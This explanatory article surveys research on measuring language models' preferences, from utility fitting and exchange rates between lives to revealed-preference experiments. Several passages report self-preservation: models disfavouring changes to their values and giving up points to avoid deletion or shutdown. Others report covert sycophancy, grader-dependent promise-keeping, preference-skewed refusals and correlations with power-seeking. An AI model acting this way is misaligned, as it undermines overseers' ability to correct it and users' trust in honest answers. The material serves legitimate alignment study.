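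The researchers also checked the scale by offering models gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and fitting a utility to each gamble as if it were any other outcome. If $100 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of −1, the gamble should have a utility of 0. The fitted utilities were closer to the expected utilities in more capable models. The same was true when the model had to work out the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of wins by individual candidates, weighted by their chances.

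A program that compares sentence lengths would fail this test. Passing it is the best evidence that the gaps between utilities are meaningful, because von Neumann and Morgenstern also defined such gaps by choices between lotteries. But passing does not show whose evaluation the numbers represent, because a model that accurately predicted how good each outcome would seem to a sensible person could also pass.

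### What the models appeared to value

To study patience, the researchers asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model treated as equal to $1,000 now. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which a dollar n months away is worth 1/(1 + kn) dollars today. If k is 0.1, $1,000 now is worth as much as $2,000 in 10 months or $7,000 in 60 months. Under exponential discounting that halves a sum's value every 10 months, the 60-month figure would be $64,000, so a hyperbolic discounter gives the distant future more weight.

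Hyperbolic discounting can also reverse an agent's preferences over time. With k at 0.1, an agent takes $1,000 today over $1,080 next month, because the later sum is worth only $982 to it. But it prefers $1,080 in 61 months to $1,000 in 60, since these are worth about $152 and $143. In five years, when the $1,000 is available immediately, the agent will prefer that instead. So answers that fit one utility function today may conflict with the agent's later answers. People discount hyperbolically too, and a model trained on their writing may simply answer as they would.

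Mazeika and colleagues scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI, and separated coercive power, which requires physical force, from other kinds. The models' utilities correlated moderately with non-coercive power, and no more strongly in larger models. The correlation with coercive power fell as models became more capable and became strongly negative, although it was still high in a few capable models. The correlation with non-coercive power fits the idea that power helps with most goals. But one of the outcomes, becoming chief technology officer of Google, also brings money and interesting work, and we can't tell from a correlation whether a model chose it for the power, the money or the work.

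Models also appeared to value some outcomes as means to others. The researchers tested this in 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations that could lead to a good or a bad ending. For example, if hard work leads to a promotion 70% of the time and idleness 20% of the time, and only the promotion matters, then hard work should have a value of 0.7 and idleness 0.2. Larger models' utilities fitted this pattern better. The fit was much worse when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely.

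Larger models gave lower utility to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. Mazeika and colleagues stress that this does not mean current models actively resist such changes. Training can shift the utilities considerably. When the researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73% to 91%.

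### Ten lives for one

The best-known results concern exchange rates. The researchers asked about different quantities of a good, such as lives saved in a particular country, and fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

to the utility of N units. They then calculated how many units of one good had the same utility as a given number of units of another. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Arctotherium, in *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*, repeated the exercise on newer models with a similar method, and the post's introduction gives GPT-4o's original ranking of 11 countries. Nigerian lives came first, at about 20 times the value of American ones, which came last.

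To see when such a rate exists, set the utility of N units of the first good equal to that of M units of the second. This gives

M = N^(a₁/a₂) × e^((b₁ − b₂)/a₂).

If the slopes a₁ and a₂ are equal, M is a fixed multiple of N, and that multiple is the exchange rate. Otherwise the rate depends on the quantity. Suppose the slope and intercept are both 2 for the first good and both 1 for the second.

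| Units of the first good | Utility | Equivalent units of the second good | Second good per unit of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 6.6 | 272 | 27 |
| 100 | 11.2 | 27,183 | 272 |

The answer also depends on where the comparison starts. One unit of the second good has a utility of 1, as do 0.61 units of the first, so the rate is about 1.6 instead of 2.7. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions to get a single figure for each pair of goods. That figure describes the model's choices at every quantity only if the slopes match.

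Even when the slopes are equal, a large exchange rate can result from a weak preference. The rate is then e^((b₁ − b₂)/a), where a is the shared slope and b₁ and b₂ are the intercepts. Suppose the intercepts differ by 0.23 and each outcome's utility has a variance of 0.5. When the numbers of lives are equal, the model picks the favoured country only 59% of the time. If a is 1, the exchange rate is about 1.3. If a is 0.1, it is about 10, because utility rises so slowly with the number of lives that it takes ten times as many to offset the same slight preference.

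The logarithmic curve fitted GPT-4o's utilities closely, and the researchers excluded goods for which it did not fit. Models generally assign higher utility to outcomes in which more lives are saved. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting and found an average correlation of 0.9998 between the ranking of outcomes by number saved and their ranking by utility, within each country, religion or animal species. Because this correlation compares only rankings, it would be just as high if the slope were tiny. To judge how strongly a model favours one country, a reader needs the slope and the choice probabilities as well as the exchange rate.

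### A button for "no preference"

A forced choice can make indifference look like a preference. Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between $3,000 and a car, and it answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently picked the money when they raised the sum to $10,000 and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They concluded that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A". Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, which made the fitted utilities considerably better at predicting other choices.

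The example would look the same if GPT-4o had a preferential gap between money and cars that ran from, say, $2,000 to $5,000, because the jumps to $1,000 and $10,000 are too large to distinguish such a gap from indifference.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the 11 countries on a five-point scale whose midpoint meant no preference. It chose the midpoint for every pair. When they removed the midpoint, a hierarchy of countries reappeared. They averaged the ratings instead of fitting utility curves, so the experiment does not reproduce the exchange rates, but it does show that the inequality depends on how the researcher asks the question.

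Khan and colleagues think the hierarchy is largely a product of the forced choice. It doesn't seem to come from a habit of picking one letter, because both studies compared the countries in both orders. But the neutral answers could also be misleading, since developers train models to say that all lives are equal, and Mazeika and colleagues observe that GPT-4o may deny its bias when asked directly. Keeping the neutral option but making the numbers of lives unequal could settle part of the question. A model that values all lives equally should choose to save two Americans over one Japanese person, but a model that values one Japanese life as much as ten American lives should not.

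Khan and colleagues also found that small format changes affected models' answers about other values. They asked five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, and reversed the order of the answer options or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between people's answers in different countries. In another test, models compared job applicants' cover letters that expressed different cultural values. The models' ratings changed substantially when they had to give reasons first.

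### The same choice inside a news article

People rarely ask a model which state of the world it prefers, but they do ask it to write things, and it makes choices as it writes. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the forced choices inside writing tasks. Each question followed a line saying that the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and was followed by an instruction to reason within that context before answering. A neutral version contained only the question.

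Across five models and 50 outcomes, the broad order of different kinds of outcome stayed the same across contexts. The order within a kind often changed, and the median shift in exchange rates was a factor of 2.47, so a rate of 10 in one context might be about 4 or 25 in another. Choices about harm, self-preservation and fairness between groups were among the most sensitive to context. A second experiment compared 15 countries on qualities such as having better "vibes". All five models leaned further towards richer countries than their average in the neutral version, and further towards poorer ones when writing a video script. A model's answers to the neutral question therefore cannot be treated as an average of its answers in other contexts.

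Some of this variation may be reasonable. A writer can choose one example for a newspaper and another for a video without changing her values, and the video script required the model to speak as the person presenting it. Trhlik and colleagues found that rewording questions and changing the temperature had far smaller effects, so random variation does not explain the differences. Whatever the cause, an observer predicting how a model will weigh two goods in its work can rely on the rough ranking, but not on an exchange rate from a bare question.

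### More of a good thing

A utility function should also apply to new outcomes. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) took 100 of the statements from *Utility Engineering* and added six variations of each, three worse and three better. The variations changed a quality that made the outcome worth choosing. For example, a medical treatment might ease a disease, stop it or cure it. The study compared all seven versions with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model should choose an improved version over another statement at least as often as it chooses the original.

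OpenAI's GPT-5.4 met this condition at every step in only 41% of cases when it answered immediately, and in 59% when it could reason first. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 54% and 74%, and the smallest model, Nano, scored 25% and 58%. Unlike in the earlier study, coherence did not increase steadily with size, and time to reason made more difference than size did.

The test is harsh, since a single small dip anywhere among the seven versions counts as a failure. This partly explains the contrast with the near-perfect correlation for numbers of lives. Fitted utilities smooth out such dips by combining thousands of answers, and a number is easier to compare than a quality. But the dips matter for predicting a particular choice, because a utility function can describe a large set of answers well and still predict poorly what the model will choose when one of the options improves.

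### Judging what someone else would pay

Utility can be measured in prices instead of on a scale derived from noise. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for dollar amounts, though these concerned a person's preferences, not the models' own. Each model read a description of what someone wanted from a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. It then estimated how much the person would pay for an item, and how much the price of one offer would have to change for her to be indifferent between it and another.

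Suppose a model says that a traveller would pay at most $300 for a flight listed at $220, and at most $400 for one listed at $360. The first flight leaves her $80 better off and the second $40, so the second would have to be $40 cheaper to be equally attractive. If the model instead says that the second flight could cost $20 more and still be equally attractive, that answer implies she should book the second flight, whereas the maximum prices imply she should book the first.

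Ford and colleagues asked every question 15 times to separate lasting disagreements from random variation. For each set of questions, they looked for the dollar values that best reproduced the average answers. They required only that paying a dollar more makes an offer a dollar worse. They could rule out a perfect fit in all nine sets for five of the six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and in four sets for the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B.

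The remaining errors averaged 2–6% of the listed prices for flights and apartments, and 19–45% for hotels. Qwen had the largest error on hotels but failed the fewest tests, probably because its answers varied so much that lasting disagreements were hard to detect. Comparisons between the two kinds of question were the least consistent. Depending on the model, 42–88% of them disagreed by more than chance could explain. In 2–13% of comparisons, the two methods clearly favoured different offers.

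This is in some respects a stricter test than the one in *Utility Engineering*, where every answer came from the same kind of forced choice, because a model can be consistent within one format and still give conflicting answers when the format changes. The results are evidence against treating a model's dollar answers as readings from a single scale. They do not show that models lack consistent preferences of their own, since a model might be unsure about a stranger's tastes and clear about its own. It is also unknown whether people would do better, because the study had no human participants and people's stated prices also depend on how someone asks.

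### One behaviour, many goals

It may be better to watch what a system does than to ask it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with an observed policy, assumes that it is optimal, and looks for the reward function it maximises. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out to make this method practical.

Many reward functions usually fit the same observed policy. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that every policy is optimal if the reward is zero everywhere, so zero reward is always a possible explanation. Ng and Russell therefore needed a rule for choosing between rewards, and they preferred rewards under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by a wide margin.

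More varied observations can also help if the observer knows how the agent makes mistakes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch studied agents that choose by a known random rule, picking better actions more often than worse ones. They showed that an observer can resolve the ambiguity by watching such an agent pursue the same reward under two different discount rates, or in sufficiently different environments. As in Thurstone's method, the randomness helps the observer infer how much better one action is than another.

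When the observer does not know how rational the agent is, the problem is much worse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy:

p(R) = π.

The observer sees only the agent's policy, π. For any policy and any reward, some planner would produce that policy from that reward. A man who eats cake every afternoon may want cake and be good at getting what he wants, he may hate cake and reliably do the opposite of what he wants, or he may want nothing and follow a fixed routine. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, even in situations the observer has not yet seen.

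Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program, so the explanation that the man hates cake is nearly as simple as the explanation that he likes it. The explanation that he follows a fixed routine may be simpler than either, since it only has to describe what he does.

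A realistic account of a person is probably longer than these. It has to include her biases in detail, such as how far an irrelevant number affects what she will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann do not prove this part of their argument, but it is plausible because psychologists have found it hard to separate people's mistakes from their wishes. They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake, and that behaviour alone cannot supply them. People evidently share many of these assumptions, because they often agree about what others want.

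The fitted utilities of language models also depend on such assumptions. Using Thurstone's formula means assuming that a model picks the outcome it values more, apart from random error. But a model might instead choose the answer that its training rewarded, or the one it expects from the helpful assistant it is playing. If these answers are consistent, they will produce few preference cycles and sensible choices between lotteries, even if they don't reflect what the model values. This possibility is plausible, because the late o3 checkpoint kept or broke its promise depending on what it thought the grader rewarded.

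### How much does a goal explain?

One can ask how well a given goal predicts what a system does, instead of asking which goal the system has. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases a measure on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour.

In one example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right, at random, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. We can use this goal to predict the mouse's behaviour if we assume that it chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where β represents how reliably it pursues the goal. The β that best predicts its behaviour is ln 2, which gives an 80% probability of going towards the cheese.

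The measure is the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gives to what the mouse actually does, minus the same average for random guessing:

(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0. Changing the unit or zero point of the utility function does not change the score. A system also scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect, as a rock does for any goal about the movements of the planets.

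This adds a measure of degree that inverse reinforcement learning lacks, since inverse reinforcement learning finds a best-fitting reward even for a system with no goals. In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues found that scores fell as they made an agent act at random more often. Scores for the intended goal also fell when they enlarged the target, because an agent could then reach it by accident. When they searched for any goal that fitted the agent's behaviour, scores stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest part of the target and so seemed to want that part in particular.

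The measure does not remove the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, unless one adds a minus sign for doing worse than chance. Means and ends can also be hard to separate. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's actions affect a final result only through an intermediate one, the agent will seem at least as directed towards the intermediate result as towards the final one. For example, if a music fan's actions affect whether she hears a concert only by getting her a ticket, her behaviour will be at least as good evidence that she wants tickets as that she wants music.

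The score also depends on which results the observer considers. If those results are the agent's own actions, any agent that never acts at random gets the highest possible score, because one can always invent a utility function that rewards exactly what it did. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that applying the measure to the text a language model produces would not be very insightful. An answer of "A" or "B" is such text. To learn much from the measure, researchers would have to give the model choices that change something outside its answer, and be able to run other policies in the same environment for comparison.

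## Do an AI system's measured preferences hold when acting on them costs something?

A language model gives up nothing when it answers "A" or "B" in a survey, unlike the diner who pays to swap her pizza. Researchers have therefore begun to test models with choices that require them to give something up. The orderly preferences that models state in surveys hold in some of these tests and disappear in others.

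### What could a model pay with?

A chat model has no money of its own and usually starts each conversation with no memory of the last, so researchers have tried substitutes for payment. A model can give up points in a game, put more effort into a piece of writing, take on a longer job, or do one task instead of another.

None of these clearly works like money. A diner always wants more dollars, and a dollar she saves on one pizza can be spent on the next. A point earned in one conversation is worthless in the next, and the model may pursue points only because of an instruction in the prompt. With effort and length, nobody knows whether a model prefers to do less work.

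### A prize for good writing

The most direct test of effort is Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman's *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first fitted utilities to forced choices made by seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The models chose between outcomes involving lives saved in various countries and religions, animals saved, and government policies. The utilities predicted about 94% of the choices left out of the fitting.

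The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. The researchers paired texts that a model had written for the same task, one for an outcome in the top third of that model's own ranking and one for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models judged each pair in both orders, without seeing the promised outcomes.

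The researchers ran three further comparisons to check that something could change the quality of the writing. The table leaves out ties.

| Text whose wins are counted | Text it competed with | Comparisons won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize the model ranked high | Prize it ranked low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Prompt ends with a plea for maximum effort | No plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Prompt calls the model "world-class" | Prompt calls it "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
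| Harmful prize | No prize | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

A better prize made no reliable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the plea for effort helped in 25. The plea also lengthened the reports on technical failures by 66 words on average, compared with about 2 for the better prize.

### How much does the null result show?

An agent that wants a prize will work harder for it only if the extra work raises its chance of winning by enough to make up for the effort. Suppose extra effort raises that chance from 50% to 60%. The agent then gains 1 unit of expected utility if the prize is worth 10, and 0.2 if the prize is worth 2. If making the effort loses the agent 0.5 units, it will do so only for the better prize. If it loses nothing, the agent will do its best for both prizes, and the judges will see no difference between the texts.

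Equal quality could mean that the models wanted both prizes and worked as hard as they could for each. The results of the plea for effort count against this explanation. The prompts already promised money for a children's hospital, and adding the plea still improved the texts. Zhou and Ackerman also found that texts written for high-ranked prizes were no better than those written for the hospital prize without the plea, winning 48.6% of comparisons. The models could therefore have written better texts for the high-ranked prizes but did not.

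Pairs of prizes with a larger gap in utility did not reliably show a larger difference in writing quality, and the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better writing than no prize at all. Similarity between the prizes therefore does not explain the lack of effect. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays did not help either.

The models may not have believed the promises, since it would be unusual for a sponsor to save a thousand people because of an essay. They wrote worse when a win would fund something harmful, which shows that they read this part of the prompt. But a model that has learned to avoid helping with harmful projects could react to the description without believing that anyone would fund the project.

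Stakes may also play no part in determining how hard a model works. Training rewards a good answer whatever is promised in the prompt, so a model may learn one standard of work for every request. The plea for effort would still have an effect, because it turns the request into one for more careful text. The model then writes a longer text with rarer words, which the judges tend to prefer. On this reading, the plea's effect shows that models follow instructions and that the judges can detect better writing, but not that anything can motivate the models. The prompts may also have weakened the prize's effect by instructing the models to focus solely on the topic.

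The experiment is therefore strong evidence that survey utilities do not predict how well these models write. Zhou and Ackerman also infer that seemingly misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. The writing tests alone do not establish this, because a preference might influence what a model recommends or agrees to do without affecting the quality of its essays.

### Advice, refusals and correct answers

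In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested several kinds of behaviour in the same five leading models, from two unnamed developers. They asked the models to compare 72 possible donation recipients and to rank 36 of them directly. The direct ranking closely matched the one implied by the comparisons.

In separate conversations, a user asked which of two recipients to donate to. The models' advice correlated with their own preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to divide, the models allocated more to recipients they preferred. All five models also refused more often to advise on recipients they preferred less.

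The researchers then gave the models BoolQ, a reading test with yes-or-no questions, and told them that correct answers would help the user win money for one of the recipients. Two models answered slightly more accurately for recipients they preferred, two showed no significant difference, and one tended to be less accurate for them. For the model with the clearest effect, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. On longer tasks that required web searches or hacking, no model showed a significant effect, although these tests were too small to detect a slight one.

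The preferences were the same throughout, so the difference must come from what the model had to do to act on them. The model gives up nothing by advising a user to donate to a charity it prefers, and the prompt acknowledged that the decision was subjective, so giving this advice is much like answering a second survey. A wrong answer on the reading test, by contrast, means failing at the task the user has set. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may suppress their preferences in such cases. Alternatively, the preferences may be shallow associations from the training data, strong enough to order a list but too weak to affect much else.

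Refusals fall somewhere in between, since a model that refuses also fails to help. Only three of the models ever refused in the reading test. One refused more often when the money would go to recipients it liked less, and another refused more often when it would go to recipients it liked more. The first sometimes objected that answering would be cheating, and it raised this objection more often for recipients it disliked, a pattern that a developer would have missed by reading only its explanations.

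### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models pairs of tasks. In each trial, a model named its preferred task on the first line of its reply and then had to do it.

In one experiment, models chose between two versions of the same task, one with twice as many items as the other. Three tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke meanings for acronyms). The researchers measured the work in tokens, the pieces of text a model produces. For the same number of tokens, models generally chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, and this difference tended to be larger in more capable models.

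In a second experiment, models chose which questions to answer. Most came from Quora, but the researchers added 20 "leisure" questions. To make these, they let models write essays on any subject, then had a language model write questions that such essays would answer. Of 400 essays on freely chosen subjects, 84% were contemplative in tone, and memory and attention were common subjects. Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to every other kind, including requests to explain a concept or fix a technical problem.

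Models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The effect was 310 points on the Elo scale used in chess ratings, which means a model would pick an otherwise similar question instead about 86% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, since the model avoids saying something unflattering by answering a different question.

They argue that developers did not train models to have many of these preferences, because customers want help with tedious work and honest answers. Other explanations are possible. A list of 160 temperatures offers more chances to make a mistake than a list of 80, so a model trained to be accurate might avoid the longer list. The leisure questions were also the only ones in the main set that a language model had written, so models may have liked their style as well as their subjects.

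### Coherence and the first option on the page

More capable models made fewer circular choices among the questions, as Mazeika and colleagues had found for stated preferences. The correlation between capability and the logarithm of the rate of circular choices was −0.67.

Some of the weaker models, however, chose mostly by the order of the options. In a third experiment, the models chose between tasks from GDPval, a set of realistic professional tasks from 44 occupations. Llama 3.3 70B favoured whichever task came first by odds of 257 to 1, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second by about 40 to 1. The bias averaged about 11 to 1 among models that did not reason before answering and less than 2 to 1 among those that could reason first.

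Wang and colleagues removed this bias from their preference scores but not from their count of circular choices. When they left out the most biased models, the correlation for questions weakened slightly to −0.60. For professional tasks it shrank to −0.25, which could easily be chance. They prefer the unfiltered figures because a model that chooses in circles is incoherent whatever the cause. But results from a model that just takes the first option are little help in judging whether capable models have more consistent preferences about work. The evidence that they do is fairly good for questions and weak for professional tasks.

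### Is doing the task a cost?

Economists often hold people to one of their choices, because a person who must eat the meal she picks has a reason to pick honestly. Wang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to models. This rules out one kind of empty answer, in which a model names a task it would never carry out. The researchers cut off work on the professional tasks after 300 tokens, but the models had no warning of this when they chose.

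For a person, though, the chosen task also takes time she could have spent on something else. A model in these experiments had nothing else to do. Both options required work, and it could not save tokens for a later conversation. Its choice therefore shows which task it is disposed to take, but not what it would give up to get that task.

The comparison of lengths comes closest to measuring how much a model will give up to act on a preference, since the longer version always had twice as many items. But the more capable reasoning models became more willing to choose the longer version of creative tasks and more reluctant to choose the longer version of tedious ones. If a model sometimes chooses more text and sometimes less, a thousand tokens cannot be a fixed unit for measuring what it gives up.

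Researchers could still measure a model's exchange rate between two tasks by offering it, for example, 20 Roman numerals or some number of crossword clues, and varying the number of clues until it chose each option equally often. Wang and colleagues always offered two amounts of the same task, so their results do not give such rates.

The choices seem fairly repeatable. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports a separate experiment in which a model's fitted utilities for tasks correlated at 0.94 with those from three repeat runs. This repeatability does not show what the model would give up to satisfy its preferences.

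### One point against a penalty

What a model gives up is easier to measure in a game, where it can be counted in points. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), models earned points for their choices, but some choices came with a stated amount of pain or pleasure. All nine models chose the most points when no pain or pleasure was involved. Four of them gave up points to avoid pain or gain pleasure once its stated intensity was high enough.

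*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) replaces pain with things that might matter more to an AI system. The model's goal is to get as many points as possible. It picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. If it picks 3, it also receives a penalty, such as deletion, shutdown, closer human oversight or a loss of computing power, with a severity from 0 (none) to 10. In another version there is no penalty, but picking 2 earns the model free time.

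The researchers tested eight models with six kinds of consequence, making 48 combinations. They found no trade-off between points and the consequence in 26 combinations, and judged the pattern coherent in only five. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, gave up the extra point to avoid even the mildest risk of deletion but ignored every other penalty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the risk of deletion up to level 4 and avoided it from level 5.

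The figure of five depends on a strict standard. A model counted as coherent only if its share of 3s never moved the wrong way from one level to the next, so a small random reversal was enough to fail. In some of the remaining 17 combinations, which the researchers called weak, the model went from always picking 3 to never picking it. Sonnet 4.5 did so when the penalty was a restriction on its capabilities.

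The game also always makes a model give up exactly one point when it picks 2 instead of 3. The results therefore show how severe a penalty must be to outweigh one point, but not how many points a model would give up to avoid being deleted. To measure that, the researchers would have to hold the penalty fixed and raise the reward for accepting it.

A bigger difficulty is that the prompt told the models to maximise their points, so a model that always picks 3 may be indifferent to shutdown or may be following instructions. Mikaelson and colleagues also considered whether models avoid deletion or shutdown because they could not earn points in later rounds. They told the models that the current round was the last, which should have removed this reason. The resulting behaviour did not fit a purely strategic explanation.

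### Trading one mistake for another

A doctor who wants to miss fewer illnesses must accept more false alarms. If we know how likely she thought each illness was, we can therefore infer from her decisions how she weighs the two mistakes.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to four models, including two versions of GPT-5 that differed in how much they reasoned. In each simulated case, the researchers asked a model how likely the patient was to have a disease. Separately, they asked it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision.

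Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed illness costs 4 and deferring costs 0.5. If the probability of illness is p, the expected costs are

diagnose: 1 − p; rule out: 4p; defer: 0.5.

The model should rule out the disease when p is below 12.5%, diagnose it when p is above 50%, and defer in between. Conversely, an observer who sees a model switch at 12.5% and 50% can infer that it treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm.

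The researchers inferred the penalties that best explained each model's decisions, allowing for some randomness, and also asked the models what penalties they would use. The stated penalties matched between 24% and 58% of the models' decisions, while the inferred penalties matched between 61% and 82%. The models' stated penalties for missed illnesses, relative to false alarms, were higher than their decisions implied.

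The inferred costs had an advantage because the researchers had fitted them to the decisions. Some models also deferred in nearly every case of some diseases, which a very low cost of deferring easily explains. Still, an account that matches only a quarter of a model's decisions describes its behaviour poorly.

The inferred costs also changed with the prompt. When it included the probability of illness, models deferred less and behaved as if deferring cost more. This happened even when the probability was the model's own earlier estimate, so including it changed the apparent preference without adding evidence. Telling a model which costs to use usually moved its decisions in the right direction, though often too little or too far. GPT-5's decisions moved the wrong way in 25% of settings with minimal reasoning and in 12.5% with more reasoning.

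### Separating preferences from mistakes

Anyone who assumes that an AI system always chooses what it prefers will mistake its errors for preferences. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts therefore estimate preferences and errors together in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026).

In one of their games, two players each receive 10 tokens and decide how many to contribute. Suppose each token a player contributes returns 0.6 to her and gives 0.8 to her partner. Contributing all 10 then costs her 4 tokens and earns her partner 8. If she gives her partner's payoff a weight of a and her own a weight of 1 − a, contributing is worth

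8a − 4(1 − a),

so she should contribute whenever a is above one third.

To allow for mistakes, the researchers assume, as MacDermott and colleagues did for the mouse and its cheese, that better actions are more likely but not certain. If contributing everything and contributing nothing were the only options, the chance of contributing would be

P = 1/(1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is the value of contributing divided by 10, and β is how precisely the player chooses. A player with a = 0.5 and β = 5 contributes 73% of the time. So does a player with a = 0.4 and β = 12.5, who cares less about her partner but chooses more carefully.

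A different offer distinguishes the two players. If each contributed token gives the partner only 0.5, the first player contributes 56% of the time and the second 38%. Abels and colleagues therefore used 500 versions of each of three games. Their full method also allows for random slips, short-sighted planning and a habit of repeating the previous move. It still depends on assumptions about what mistakes look like, and they acknowledge that it does not uniquely separate preferences from errors.

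Three models, from the Gemma, Muse and Qwen families, played the games and took 15 tests of generosity and environmental concern, ten of them established and five newly designed. In the tests, all three models gave about equal weight to their own payoff and another person's. In the games, the weight on the partner's payoff fell almost to zero, and concern for the environment also fell. The gap remained in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, so poor planning cannot explain all of it.

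The researchers also told the models what to value, and the models usually followed the broad priorities but not their exact balance. A model instructed to care only about the environment gave it an average weight of 0.99 in a game about avoiding a collective loss, but 0.42 in a game about a shared resource. The models were not just making mistakes while pursuing the instructed goals, because the researchers predicted new choices less accurately when they assumed the instructed preferences and let only the mistakes vary.

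### Why the studies seem to disagree

Most of these results can be explained by whether the prompt set a goal. A model's own tendencies can decide a choice that the prompt leaves open, such as which charity to recommend, which question to answer or how to weigh two medical errors. A preference usually has little effect when acting on it would mean doing worse at a goal the prompt sets, such as a correct answer, a winning essay or the most points.

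| Study | What acting on the preference requires | Does a preference show? |
|---|---|---|
| Slama and colleagues, advice | Nothing | Yes, in all five models |
| Wang and colleagues | Forgoing another task | Yes, with strong position biases in some models |
| Yamin and colleagues | Accepting more of one error to avoid another | Yes, but it changes with the prompt |
| Mikaelson and colleagues | Giving up one point | In some cases, mainly for severe penalties |
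| Slama and colleagues, reading test | Answering less accurately for some recipients | Barely, and not in every model |
| Zhou and Ackerman | Writing better for some prizes than others | No |

The exceptions mostly involve things that safety training covers. Models wrote worse when the prize was harmful, and Claude Opus 4.1 gave up a point to avoid deletion. Training may have taught models that some considerations override the task, but not that a preference for one country or charity over another does.

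This explanation does not cover the results of Abels and colleagues, who found that models were generous in tests and selfish in games, even though both involved giving up imaginary tokens. The models may have taken on different roles in the two settings, treating a question about sharing as a call for generosity but trying to win the games. Preferences estimated in one game helped predict choices in the others, so the selfishness was fairly consistent across games.

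To learn what a model would give up for an activity it prefers, researchers need a scarce resource that the model's instructions leave it free to spend. Wang and colleagues came close when they gave models free time with a computer and internet access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Each session ended after ten turns, so using a turn on one activity left fewer for others, but the prompt did not mention the limit. If a model knew how many turns it had, and some activities took more turns than others, its choices would begin to resemble those of a consumer with a budget.
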